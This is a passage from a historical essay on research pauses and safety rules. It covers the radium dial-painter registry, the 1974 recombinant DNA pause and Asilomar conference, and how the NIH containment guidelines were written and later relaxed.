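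plutonium's toxicity in people ÷ radium's toxicity in people = plutonium's toxicity in dogs ÷ radium's toxicity in dogs

Scientists could measure everything on the right-hand side, and the figure for radium in people had come from the dial painters. Evans called the 0.1 limit a "pivot point" for other substances that settle in bone. The method still depends on assuming that the ratio is about the same in dogs and people, though this is much more plausible than assuming that the doses are the same.

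### The Argonne follow-up

After the war, groups at MIT, Argonne and the New Jersey health department looked for more people who had taken in radium. There was no register, so Charles Miller, an Argonne scientist, found painters in Illinois by asking those he knew for their coworkers' names. A 1924 photograph of 98 painters helped greatly. Others used city directories and company lists. The researchers also exhumed more than 100 bodies. In 1969 the government brought the work together at Argonne, largely because Evans was about to retire and wanted somebody to continue it.

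By the end of 1990 the files covered 6,675 exposed people, including dial workers, patients and radium chemists. The researchers had measured 2,383 of them. They knew of 85 bone cancers, 64 of them in people they had measured, and 37 cancers of the sinuses or the air spaces behind the ear.

To compare people measured at different ages, researchers estimated how much radium had originally entered each person's blood. They multiplied the activity of radium-228, a more harmful form in some of the paint, by two and a half. The lowest intake in anyone with bone cancer was 100 microcuries. The disease occurred in 64 of the 282 people (23%) with at least that intake and in none of the 2,101 with less.

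A dial painter could reach that level quickly. Flinn's half gram of paint contained 2.5 microcuries of radium on one estimate of its strength and 13 to 17 on another. The body absorbs about a fifth of the radium a person swallows, so a painter would have absorbed 100 microcuries after six weeks to nine months of work.

The 23% figure is probably too high, because researchers learned of many people only after they fell ill. Evans tried to separate these cases from the rest. Among people with high doses, he found 19 tumours in the 67 he considered suitable for statistics (28%) and 24 in the 35 he considered unsuitable (69%). A 1983 study of dial painters found 42 bone cancers, but only 13 when it excluded women who had died within two years of being measured.

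Other biases ran in the opposite direction. Some of the most heavily exposed painters died before any study began, and survivors were easier to trace. For years Miller looked only for women who had started work before July 1925, since later workers had little radium in them. That made sense for finding injuries, but not for working out how common they were.

The lack of bone cancers at low doses is more convincing. If sick people were especially likely to come forward, cancers at low doses should have been overrepresented too, but there were none. This does not prove that there is a safe threshold. Many of the 2,101 people had intakes far below 100 microcuries, so they provide little evidence about the risk just under that level. In 1970 one researcher tested a model in which risk rises in proportion to dose. It predicted 3.4 tumours in a group that had none. If the model were right, there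 would be about a 3% chance of seeing no tumours, and he did not think this was enough to reject it. Rowland's last analysis found that a threshold of 79 microcuries fitted the bone cancers well, but so did a very steep curve with no threshold.

Scientists had expected radium in bone to cause leukaemia, since blood cells form in the marrow, but the follow-up found no clear excess of cases. Breast cancer was more common than expected at some factories, but nobody could show that radium was the cause. Apart from those who died of the known radium cancers, the women in the main survival study lived as long as other women of their age.

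### What a registry can do

This knowledge could only come from observing people who had been exposed to radium, so delaying the use of radium paint would not have produced it. The bone cancers appeared between five and 63 years after exposure, which means the full answer took a lifetime to emerge. Measurements of 27 people by 1941 helped protect wartime dial painters, and later workers handling plutonium, which had not been discovered when the first painters fell ill.

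But the most important protection, the end of lip-pointing, did not depend on a registry. Employers ended the practice because of Martland's findings, lawsuits and newspaper stories, long before anyone had worked out a safe dose. Argonne National Laboratory's history reports no radium cancers in anyone who started dial painting after 1925, around when lip-pointing stopped. The limit may have kept exposures low when the industry expanded during the war, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the earlier change in working habits.

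Researchers also did not need the industry to continue in order to learn. In 1929 a US Department of Labor report argued that the public did not need radium dials and that the government should prohibit them. If the government had done so, researchers could still have followed the people already exposed, who included everyone in the industry known to have developed a radium cancer. A registry is therefore a poor argument against a pause, because the two can run together. The registry is most valuable for people whom a pause comes too late to help.

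Starting earlier would also have been much better. The electroscope Hughes used was based on a design published in 1915, two years before the wartime boom in dial painting. An employer who kept a list of workers and tested their breath each year could have seen radium building up before anyone's jaw decayed. Instead, researchers had to reconstruct doses decades later from the fraction of a per cent of the radium that remained.

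The people traced received modest benefits. Argonne paid their expenses, examined them and sent the results to their doctors, which may have led to some earlier diagnoses. But there was no effective way to remove the radium from their bones, and in 1972 the research centre's advisers recommended that it not provide treatment.

Researchers did not always treat their subjects honestly. In 1945 and 1946, doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body excretes it. When Argonne traced the survivors in the 1970s, its government funders allowed the work only if staff did not tell patients or their families that it concerned plutonium. Government inspectors later found a memo about this and concluded that the patients had not given valid consent. Such secrecy is wrong, and it also threatens the research, because a registry needs people to keep coming back for decades.

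Tracing people for life also requires an institution that lasts as long as they do. Argonne had planned to follow everyone it had measured until they died, but funding shrank during the 1980s. The Department of Energy ended the programme in September 1993, when more than 1,000 of those people were still alive.

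## Did the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA buy time?

The first protection rules for X-rays and radium appeared after people had already been injured, but scientists working on recombinant DNA paused part of their research before it had harmed anyone.

To make recombinant DNA, a biologist cuts DNA from two organisms and joins the pieces. Some enzymes that cut DNA leave short loose ends, which stick to any DNA cut by the same enzyme. Another enzyme then seals the join. One of the pieces is often a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. A bacterium that takes up the altered ring copies the foreign gene too, and so do its descendants. Biologists usually did this in *E. coli*, a well-studied bacterium that also lives in the human gut.

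In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, into the bacterium *E. coli*. She wanted the bacteria to copy the virus's genes so that she could study them. She described the plan on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg and urged him to stop. Pollack feared that the bacteria would escape, settle in people's intestines and spread a gene that causes cancer.

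Berg was annoyed but consulted colleagues. One of them, David Baltimore of MIT, recalled that they thought the probability of harm was small but "could not argue that it was zero". The remark appears in Grace (2015), *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study that checks the usual story of the pause against the participants' accounts.

Berg called off the experiment that winter. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague found a much easier way to join DNA, which Mertz used to make SV40 recombinants. But she sterilised them instead of putting them into bacteria, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Berg's laboratory lost its lead because of this restraint. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hallway, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, got bacteria to copy recombinant plasmids. Cohen and Boyer later became the technique's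 legal inventors.

Pollack's worry about escape was reasonable, given how biologists worked at the time. Many sucked liquids into glass tubes by mouth and poured cultures down the sink. When Berg had his laboratory staff tested for antibodies to SV40, the tests showed that all of them had been exposed to the virus, though none was reported ill.

### What the Berg letter asked for

Boyer described the new results in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small research meeting in New Hampshire. The participants voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. The two chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), wrote that some hybrid molecules were "potentially hazardous to both laboratory workers and the public" and suggested a committee to study the problem, but they did not propose a pause.

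The Academy asked Berg to lead the committee. By the time it met in April 1974, Boyer, Cohen and one of Berg's students had put frog DNA into bacteria, and other laboratories were asking for plasmids. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some of these requests came from scientists planning the tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

The committee's letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. Its 11 signatories included Baltimore, Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

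- **Type 1:** making new plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that those strains did not already have. This included new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless the combination already existed in nature.
- **Type 2:** joining DNA from animal viruses, whether or not they cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself.

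The committee treated DNA from animals more leniently. Biologists suspected that it contained hidden tumour viruses, but the committee asked only that scientists weigh such experiments carefully. Baltimore later explained that this was partly tactical. He said the case against the first two types of experiment was obvious enough for people to accept without much thought, while the case against using animal DNA was vaguer and harder to persuade people of.

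The letter also called for the deferral to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The committee set a date only for an international meeting to discuss the matter, early in 1975, though people often describe the pause itself as having a fixed end date. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) reports that Watson suggested the meeting, partly to limit the delay.

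### Did anyone break it?

The signatories had no power to punish anyone, and a growing number of biologists could have done the experiments. Berg said decades later that the new method was simple enough to use in a high school. But the leading laboratories had some influence over supplies, because Cohen had the most useful plasmid and Boyer's laboratory was a major source of the cutting enzyme.

Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that the pause was "universally observed", and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* uses the same words. Grace agrees, but relies mainly on Berg's and Singer's recollections. Nobody inspected laboratories during the pause, and biologists could keep a breach quiet for a while. In 1977 a San Francisco laboratory used a plasmid that the federal rules that followed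 the pause did not yet allow, and the university investigated only after rumours spread.

The claim is still probably close to the truth. Academic biologists do experiments to publish them, and anyone who published a forbidden result in 1974 would have been admitting that they broke the pause. This reasoning doesn't apply to a military laboratory, or to a scientist who did the early steps in private to be ready when the pause ended.

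The pause also covered less than its reputation suggests. By the autumn of 1974, a group in Edinburgh had put mammalian DNA into a virus that infects bacteria. The letter discouraged such experiments but did not ask scientists to stop them. But some scientists postponed more work than the letter asked them to, and Distillations describes research around the world as officially or unofficially on hold.

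### What scientists learned in seven months

Scientists learned very little by experiment about the hazards during the pause. When it ended, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) acknowledged in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that little was known about whether laboratory bacteria could survive outside the laboratory, and even less about whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them. They wrote that "nothing is known" about whether bacteria carrying animal genes could infect animals or people.

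Scientists could have investigated some of this without doing anything the letter had ruled out, for example by feeding volunteers ordinary laboratory *E. coli* and seeing whether it survived. A study of how the usual laboratory strain fares in the human intestine was in print by June 1975. Such research was independent learning in the terms used earlier, the kind that makes waiting worthwhile. But the people who had paused were mostly molecular biologists, and Berg and colleagues acknowledged that molecular biologists generally did not do such experiments. The letter had asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a programme to evaluate the hazards, but that programme could hardly have reported within seven months.

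Most of the work during the pause was discussion. The organisers of the 1975 meeting set up three working groups, on plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms. Two of the chairs wrote to colleagues to ask what might go wrong. The replies included dangers the letter had not mentioned. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist, at first saw no problem with giving *E. coli* genes for digesting cellulose, the main component of dietary fibre. Four days later he wrote again to say that such bacteria might destroy the fibre in people's diets and cause bowel disease.

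Some scientists also argued that the danger was small. In September 1974 Bernard Davis, a bacteriologist at Harvard, wrote to Berg that bacteria must be picking up foreign DNA all the time, including in the gut. He argued that if the new combinations had an advantage, they would already be widespread, so only laboratory workers were at risk. Later research largely supported him, but in 1974 nobody knew how common these natural exchanges were.

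Britain set up a committee under Eric Ashby the day after the letter appeared. In January 1975 the committee reported that physical and biological barriers could keep the potential hazards under control, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025). The experts made this judgement without having measured the risk.

The most useful idea from the period was biological containment. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, came to the 1975 meeting with a proposal to cripple *E. coli* genetically so that it could not live outside a laboratory. Berg thought this changed many people's minds, because they could now work on making escape less likely even though they couldn't say how dangerous an escape would be.

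### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Almost a third came from outside the United States. The organisers also invited lawyers and about 15 journalists, who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting was over.

The 1975 Asilomar conference went badly for most of the week. Watson had turned against the pause and wanted to lift it with or without rules. Participants tended to see risks in everyone's experiments except their own, which Berg put down to self-interest. Pollack was more forgiving, saying that he was free to worry about tumour viruses because his career did not depend on the technique, and that he would probably have found excuses if it had.

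On the last evening, Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained that if an experiment injured someone, scientists and their universities could face lawsuits and visits from federal workplace inspectors. Dworkin thought the talk was elementary, but it frightened the audience. Berg called the session the turning point, because afterwards hardly anyone thought they could go home without making recommendations.

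The organisers wrote a draft overnight. They expected to lose a vote on it, so they planned to present it to the Academy as their own report without holding one. But Brenner asked for a show of hands, and the participants approved section after section with no more than five or six against.

It is therefore hard to say how close the conference came to failing. The organisers may have misjudged their audience, or the lawyers may have changed its mind in one evening. Cohen, who voted against and saw only two other hands raised with his, gave a different explanation. He said that colleagues who disagreed were afraid to speak, and Boyer called the week a nightmare.

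Some supporters of rules also had complaints. Stanley Falkow, an expert on plasmids, said that his working group had "gone to great extremes" to assess the risks, but that the organisers had overlooked much of its work and put the strictest prohibitions on people who worked with microbes. Falkow rewrote the section on plasmids after the meeting. The organisers refused to publish the group's full report because it might look like a minority opinion. Robert Sinsheimer, another participant, thought the final statement differed in several significant ways from the draft people had voted on.

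The statement matched experiments to four levels of containment:

| Estimated risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess and expect to be very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New kinds of organism that seem unlikely to be more harmful | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes spray |
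| Moderate | A real possibility of causing disease or ecological damage | Gloves, inward airflow, weakened bacteria |
| High | Potentially severe harm | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

Some experiments remained off limits, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

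Tumour-virus experiments like the one Berg had called off could now go ahead, but only in moderate containment and in bacteria shown to be unable to thrive outside the laboratory. The same conditions applied to unsorted DNA from mammals and birds, which the 1974 letter had only asked people to think about carefully. Such bacteria were not yet available, so biologists who followed the statement had to wait for them. For some experiments, the rules became stricter when the pause ended. This helps explain why Watson remembered a delay of a couple of years, although the pause itself had lasted seven months.

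### Why a voluntary pause held

The field was small, and many of its leaders had signed the letter. They were giving up experiments they wanted to do themselves; Baltimore, for instance, set aside a project on polio. Because everyone stopped together, nobody had to fear falling behind rivals by pausing, a risk Berg's laboratory had faced when it stopped alone.

Not everyone trusted this. Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zurich, reported hearing that the Americans were running a "closed shop": they had the first results and were now keeping others out. Berg seems to have understood the problem, and he told Brenner and another European scientist that people from outside the United States had to help write the recommendations. Brenner joined the organising committee.

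Most biologists also depended on the same funders and journals. Baltimore estimated that the NIH provided more than 90% of research money at the time. But Grace points out that biologists observed the pause even though the NIH had not made it a condition of funding, although it later did so for the guidelines. Biologists may still have been reluctant to annoy the people who would review their next grant application.

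The short wait probably helped too. Scientists can put off an experiment for seven months and do something else, especially if a meeting to debate lifting the restriction is already scheduled. A five-year pause would have been much harder to ask for.

The usual account is only partly right that little money was at stake. Yi reports that Stanford filed a patent application on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, in the middle of the pause. A newspaper article that spring had predicted that bacteria would make insulin. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. When a scientist who had worked with Cohen and Boyer asked Cohen about the application at Asilomar, Cohen refused to discuss it.

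But the pause did not threaten the patent, which covered methods that Cohen and Boyer had already demonstrated, and no company had investors waiting for a product. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology firms, in April 1976, more than a year after the conference. A pause would probably have been harder to arrange by then.

### Was it a mistake?

Watson later called the pause "a silly emotional response" and said he had been a "jackass" to sign the letter. He thought scientists should continue the work until they met a real danger, and wrote in 1979 that he would not spend any money trying to find out whether recombinant DNA caused disease.

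The risk turned out to be small. Berg and Singer reported in 1995 that millions of experiments had produced no documented hazard to public health. But nobody had done those experiments in 1974, so their results don't settle whether the pause was sensible. Berg said that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks, but that they had no data and had sensibly chosen caution. Grace found that scientists still disagree about whether Berg and his colleagues should have known better. MIRI, the research institute that published Grace's study, cautioned that nobody had independently checked the study's conclusions.

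Watson's alternative of learning from the first accident works if the accident is limited, but a bacterium that spreads between people may be impossible to contain. Avoiding that possibility was well worth a delay of a few months, provided that people used the time.

### The questions left out

Baltimore opened the conference by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and the use of the technique in weapons. Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist who wrote a history of the controversy, objected that this left the participants discussing only the hazards of experiments they wanted to do. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who should control research, but they did not invite him. Cobb (2025) notes in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Matthew Meselson, a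 molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was also absent.

Berg and Singer replied that the agenda was deliberately narrow because there were only a few days and the other applications were speculative and not imminent. Berg and Baltimore also thought the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. They contrasted it with later meetings on embryonic stem cells, where people disagreed about when life begins and could not agree on anything.

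This is a good defence of leaving human genetic engineering until later. It is less convincing on weapons, which were not a distant prospect. Grace notes that, after the Soviet Union collapsed, its scientists were found to have used recombinant DNA to engineer biological weapons. The group working on plasmids had thought military use was perhaps the greatest danger and had called for a treaty against it. Even so, a conference of biologists could not have stopped a secret state programme. A treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, already existed, and it came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*.

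Critics also objected to who took part. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, told the participants that they were "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments", because that was a decision for society. He had a point, since people who expect to benefit from research, professionally or otherwise, should not be the only ones deciding what risks are acceptable. At an earlier meeting about tumour viruses, for example, a Yale scientist had suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable for progress against cancer.

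The guest list was too narrow even for a discussion limited to safety. Krimsky found few participants from the health sciences and none representing environmental interests. Boyer recalled that they all arrived "not knowing much about microbiology, infectious diseases and so on". More specialists in how bacteria spread might have made the discussion of escape from the lab less speculative, without bringing in ethics or politics.

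Many of the scientists kept control of the process because they feared that outsiders would impose something worse, but outsiders got involved anyway. In 1976 the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some research at Harvard and MIT for several months while a board of residents studied it. The board then recommended rules close to the federal ones. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that local rules in the Boston area helped the biotechnology industry operate there. So the fear that the public would shut the research down was exaggerated, at least in this case.

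### What the pause achieved

The pause very probably prevented the experiments it covered, including some that other laboratories were planning. As far as anyone can tell, those experiments weren't dangerous, but if they had been, the pause would have protected people for seven months.

The pause did much less to produce understanding. The scientists who lifted it still could not answer the questions that had led them to start it. They relied on the other half of the exit rule, the promise of better ways to stop the molecules spreading, though the crippled bacteria were still under development. The restrictions changed because people had a plan for containment, a deadline and a new fear of lawsuits. McCray and colleagues' phrase "changing without learning" is a little harsh but close to accurate.

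By the calculation in the opening section, a delay that is unlikely to settle anything is worthwhile only if little is lost by waiting. The 1974 pause met that condition because it was short and stopped only a few kinds of experiment. A longer pause on the same terms would have been hard to justify without a serious programme of research into how bacteria survive and spread.

The best argument for the pause is that it led to rules that many people would otherwise have put off writing. The Academy could have held a conference without a pause in research, and the 1973 letter had asked for little more than that. But scientists who are free to continue their work have little reason to spend four days debating safety measures such as airlocks. After July 1974, anyone who wanted to do the deferred experiments needed the meeting to reach a decision. Watson had suggested the meeting, though he later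 became the fiercest opponent of the rules.

It can't be proved that the pause bought time, because no comparable country carried on without it. Britain's committee started work a day after the letter appeared and was plainly responding to it. Still, the timing in the United States suggests that the pause helped. An NIH advisory committee met on 28 February 1975, the day after the Asilomar conference ended, and adopted its recommendations as interim rules. The committee then had to write permanent rules, still without knowing whether the bacteria could survive outside a laboratory.

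## Did the containment rules of 1976 produce the knowledge needed to relax them?

The NIH advisory committee had no measurements of how dangerous any experiment was. Its members spent most of 1975 arguing over three drafts and settled the disputed points by voting. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Donald Fredrickson, the agency's new director, described this as "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". He issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. That autumn, NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) acknowledged that confidence in them rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists".

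The committee responded to its ignorance by starting with strict rules. According to *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977), containment was to start high and be lowered only when substantial new information justified it, and the NIH was to review the rules at least once a year. This is a sensible plan for an interim measure, provided that somebody collects the information and somebody has the power to act on it.

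### Matching the laboratory to the experiment

The guidelines had four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, much like the four agreed at Asilomar. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, compares P1 to any hospital laboratory that grows bacteria from patients. At P4, scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets.

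The three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3, applied to *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) traces the strain to a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s. EK1 meant ordinary K-12 with plasmids or viruses that rarely move into other bacteria. EK2 required a weakened system, in which no more than one bacterium in 100 million could keep the plasmid's or virus's genes alive outside the laboratory. The committee expected a typical accident to release a few hundred or a thousand bacteria, and with a thousand, the foreign DNA would have at most a one in 100,000 chance of surviving. EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including people or other primates.

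Each type of experiment needed a minimum level of both kinds of containment, in case one of them failed:

| Source of the DNA put into *E. coli* | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |
| Harmless plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Frogs and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 | EK2 |
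| Primates | P4, or P3 | EK2 with P4, EK3 with P3 |
| Animal viruses | P4, or P3 | EK2 with P4, EK3 with P3 |

The containment levels mostly rose with the chance that the DNA contained hidden viruses or genes that would work in the human body. For some animals, biologists could use a lower level if they took the DNA from embryos, which are less likely to carry viruses. They could also drop one level if they first purified a harmless piece of DNA to 99%.

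The guidelines still prohibited most of the work that Asilomar had ruled out. They also prohibited releasing modified organisms into the environment and making plant diseases more virulent or able to infect more species.

The scientist in charge estimated the hazard and proposed the precautions. A committee at the university checked the laboratory, and the NIH panel reviewing the grant application checked the scientist's estimate. If they couldn't agree, the case could go to the advisory committee.

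### A strain designed to be fragile

Roy Curtiss, the microbiologist who had worried about bacteria that digest dietary fibre, built the first approved EK2 strain. He called it chi-1776, after the year of American independence. It needed nutrients that are scarce outside the laboratory, and bile salts killed it. These weaknesses also made it hard to work with, because it grew slowly and traces of detergent on glassware could kill it.

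By January 1977, almost two years after Asilomar, the NIH had certified chi-1776 with two plasmids, along with one weakened virus for carrying DNA. Nobody had submitted an EK3 system, so most work with primate DNA needed a P4 laboratory. Because there were very few of these laboratories, most biologists had nowhere to do the experiments, even though the rules allowed them.

When researchers later tested disabled strains in people, more of the bacteria survived than they had predicted. EK2 approval had relied on laboratory tests, which were evidently a poor guide to survival in the human gut. The committee had been right to want a higher level that required tests in living animals, though nobody reached it.

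### Why the rules were hard to change

Fredrickson thought the guidelines clearly needed revising within six months, but they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. The NIH had promised frequent revisions without setting out a procedure for making them, and its staff had no discretion to make even minor changes. Yet Fredrickson had chosen guidelines over regulations partly because they would be easier to revise, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

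The advisory committee began revising the rules in January 1977 and proposed a complete rewrite that September. The NIH then held a public hearing and further scientific meetings, published another draft and received 170 responses to it. The health department held its own hearing before the new rules took effect on 2 January 1979.

Environmental law required federal agencies to publish an impact statement before doing anything that might significantly affect the environment. Fredrickson issued the guidelines first because he thought that scientists were losing their commitment to the Asilomar agreement and that waiting for a statement could take years. In May 1977 opponents brought two lawsuits. In one, the environmental group Friends of the Earth asked a court to stop all recombinant DNA research. The other tried to block an NIH experiment designed to measure the danger, one of the few that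 could have shown whether the plaintiffs were right to worry. A judge rejected the second request in March 1978.

### The Cambridge review and the bills in Congress

In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory for genetic research. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggested that Harvard's scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster, and the city council held a hearing that lasted until 1 a.m. The council then halted all P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT for three months, and later extended the halt.

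Talbot reports that none of the residents on the review board knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They included a nurse, an engineer, a social worker, a doctor and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and visited the laboratories. Distillations adds that they staged a debate between David Baltimore and George Wald, a fellow Nobel laureate who opposed the research. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed the next month.

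The board produced no new evidence about bacteria and relied on the same experts as everyone else for its facts. But its members had no careers at stake in the research, which partly answers the complaint at Asilomar that scientists were judging the risks of their own work. Cambridge also made the rules legally binding, as did several other towns, New York State and Maryland.

Congress could have done this for the whole country. Talbot counts 16 bills by the end of 1977, none of which reached the floor of either chamber. One proposed fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission, made up mostly of non-scientists, to license laboratories. Supporters of legislation disagreed over whether a federal law should stop towns from setting stricter rules, and scientists lobbied hard against the bills. Kennedy eventually withdrew support for his own bill.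 Recombinant DNA had not hurt anyone by then, so there was little pressure to try again.

Because the bills failed, private companies remained outside the federal rules. But the failure probably made the rules easier to relax, because the NIH could revise them as the evidence changed without waiting for Congress to amend a law.

### Falmouth

In June 1977 the NIH's advisers and other experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to discuss whether *E. coli* K-12 could become an epidemic pathogen. They agreed that the strain was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen.

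To cause an epidemic, a gut bacterium has to survive passage through the body, establish itself, cause illness and spread to other people. The K-12 strain had been grown in laboratories for about 50 years and was bad at the first steps. An experiment usually added one gene or less to the thousands it already had, and that added DNA was very unlikely to supply everything the strain lacked.

Much of this was already known. The 1976 guidelines recognised that K-12 does not usually settle in a healthy bowel. Fredrickson later regretted that the molecular biologists who wrote them had not involved more experts on infection, who understood how improbable an epidemic strain was. A similar meeting in 1974 could probably have removed much of the worry, although less evidence was available then.

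The Falmouth conclusion also covered only K-12 itself. A harmless K-12 could still pass foreign DNA to hardier bacteria on its way through the gut. Researchers had found such transfers to be rare, but by the end of 1979 they had not tested the anaerobic bacteria that make up most of the gut's population.

### The polyoma experiments

Two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, ran the experiment that opponents tried to block in court. They used polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can cause tumours in newborn rodents but does not appear to infect people. They wanted to know whether bacteria carrying the virus's DNA could infect an animal with polyoma.

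Rowe, Martin and their colleagues put the complete viral DNA into disabled *E. coli*. They gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection, checked whether the mice became infected, and compared the results with those from the natural virus and viral DNA alone. They also looked for tumours in hamsters. The test was demanding because the bacteria carried everything needed to make a virus and the mice were highly susceptible to it.

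Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice. Some preparations with two joined copies caused infections when the researchers injected them, but were far less infectious than the virus itself. Putting the DNA into bacteria reduced its ability to infect by many orders of magnitude.

Some critics thought these results called for more caution. Polyoma does not naturally travel inside bacteria, so they thought the right comparison was with no infection at all, and by that standard the experiment had revealed a new route. They had a point, but the route worked only when researchers injected particular preparations, which is very different from bacteria escaping down a sink and starting an outbreak. A more serious limitation is that the team had tested only one virus in one species of bacterium.

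The results appeared in March 1979, two months after the first relaxation of the guidelines. The 1976 rules had required the team to use a P4 laboratory and certified weakened bacteria, and the lawsuit then delayed the work further. In the preface to his memoir, Fredrickson wrote that the restrictions agreed at Asilomar had "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". The NIH did not issue a full plan for researching the risks until September 1979, more than five years after the Berg letter had asked for such a programme.

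Ordinary research under the guidelines also produced relevant knowledge. By copying animal genes in bacteria, biologists learned that many of these genes contain interruptions, called introns, which an animal cell removes before it makes a protein. Bacteria generally can't remove them, so a random piece of animal DNA is much less likely to produce a working protein in *E. coli* than people had feared. These biologists had not set out to study safety, and a complete pause in the research would have delayed the finding.

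### Brenner's scheme

British scientists wrote their own rules in 1976. Singer thought them similar to the American ones, except that they prohibited no experiments outright. Britain later adopted a different way of choosing containment, which Sydney Brenner, the biologist who had proposed crippled bacteria at Asilomar, had devised. It involved estimating three things:

- **Access:** how likely the organism is to get into a person and reach a place where it could do harm.
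- **Expression:** how likely the foreign gene is to produce its protein there.
- **Damage:** how likely that protein is to cause injury.

The assessor multiplied the three estimates, and a higher result called for stronger containment.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a biologist puts the gene for a hormone into a weakened bacterium. The chance of access is one in a million, the chance of expression is one in 1,000 and the chance of damage is one in ten:

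0.000001 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0000000001

or one in ten billion. If the biologist alters the gene so that it is certain to produce the hormone, the result rises to one in ten million. If the original gene goes into a bacterium that is certain to live in the gut, it rises to one in 10,000.

The American rules assigned a containment level mainly according to the species the DNA came from, so human DNA needed very strong containment even if the gene was harmless. Brenner's scheme focused on how an injury would happen, and it was easier to update. If researchers found that K-12 could not settle in the gut, assessors could lower the access estimate without a committee rewriting the whole system.

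The scheme is weak because its three estimates are guesses. If each is ten times too low, the result is 1,000 times too low. In its guidance, the University of York now tells scientists not to use the scheme, because it often failed to indicate the right level of containment, especially for newer and more complex modifications.

Britain revised its rules more easily than the United States did. In July 1980 a minister told Parliament that the current version dated only from that January and that the advisory group was already reviewing it (Hansard, 1980). Relaxing the guidelines would still leave the experiments subject to health and safety law.

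### What drove the relaxations

The American revision of January 1979 lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the least hazardous. New findings contributed a good deal to these changes, especially the agreement at Falmouth. Even Curtiss (1977), whose disabled strain the guidelines relied on, had come to regard experiments with K-12 as harmless and wanted the NIH to ease the rules.

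The record of experiments without apparent harm also mattered. In February 1978 Berg drafted a new letter, never published, pointing out that more than 250 studies had shown no sign of harm. This was reassuring about large risks but not small ones. If each study had a one in 1,000 chance of causing visible harm, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing none in 250 studies. The studies had also been done under containment, and any cancer they caused might take decades to appear.

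In January 1980 the NIH moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level. The polyoma results were available by then, but impatience seems to have played a larger part than it had a year earlier. Scientists had organised a letter-writing campaign for exemptions. A dissenting member of the advisory committee objected that the risk research did not justify the change, citing how well the disabled bacteria had survived. Their survival was a good reason not to rely on biological containment, but it did not show that the foreign DNA was dangerous. The NIH's decision was reasonable if one accepted the Falmouth conclusion, though important questions about gene transfer remained unanswered.

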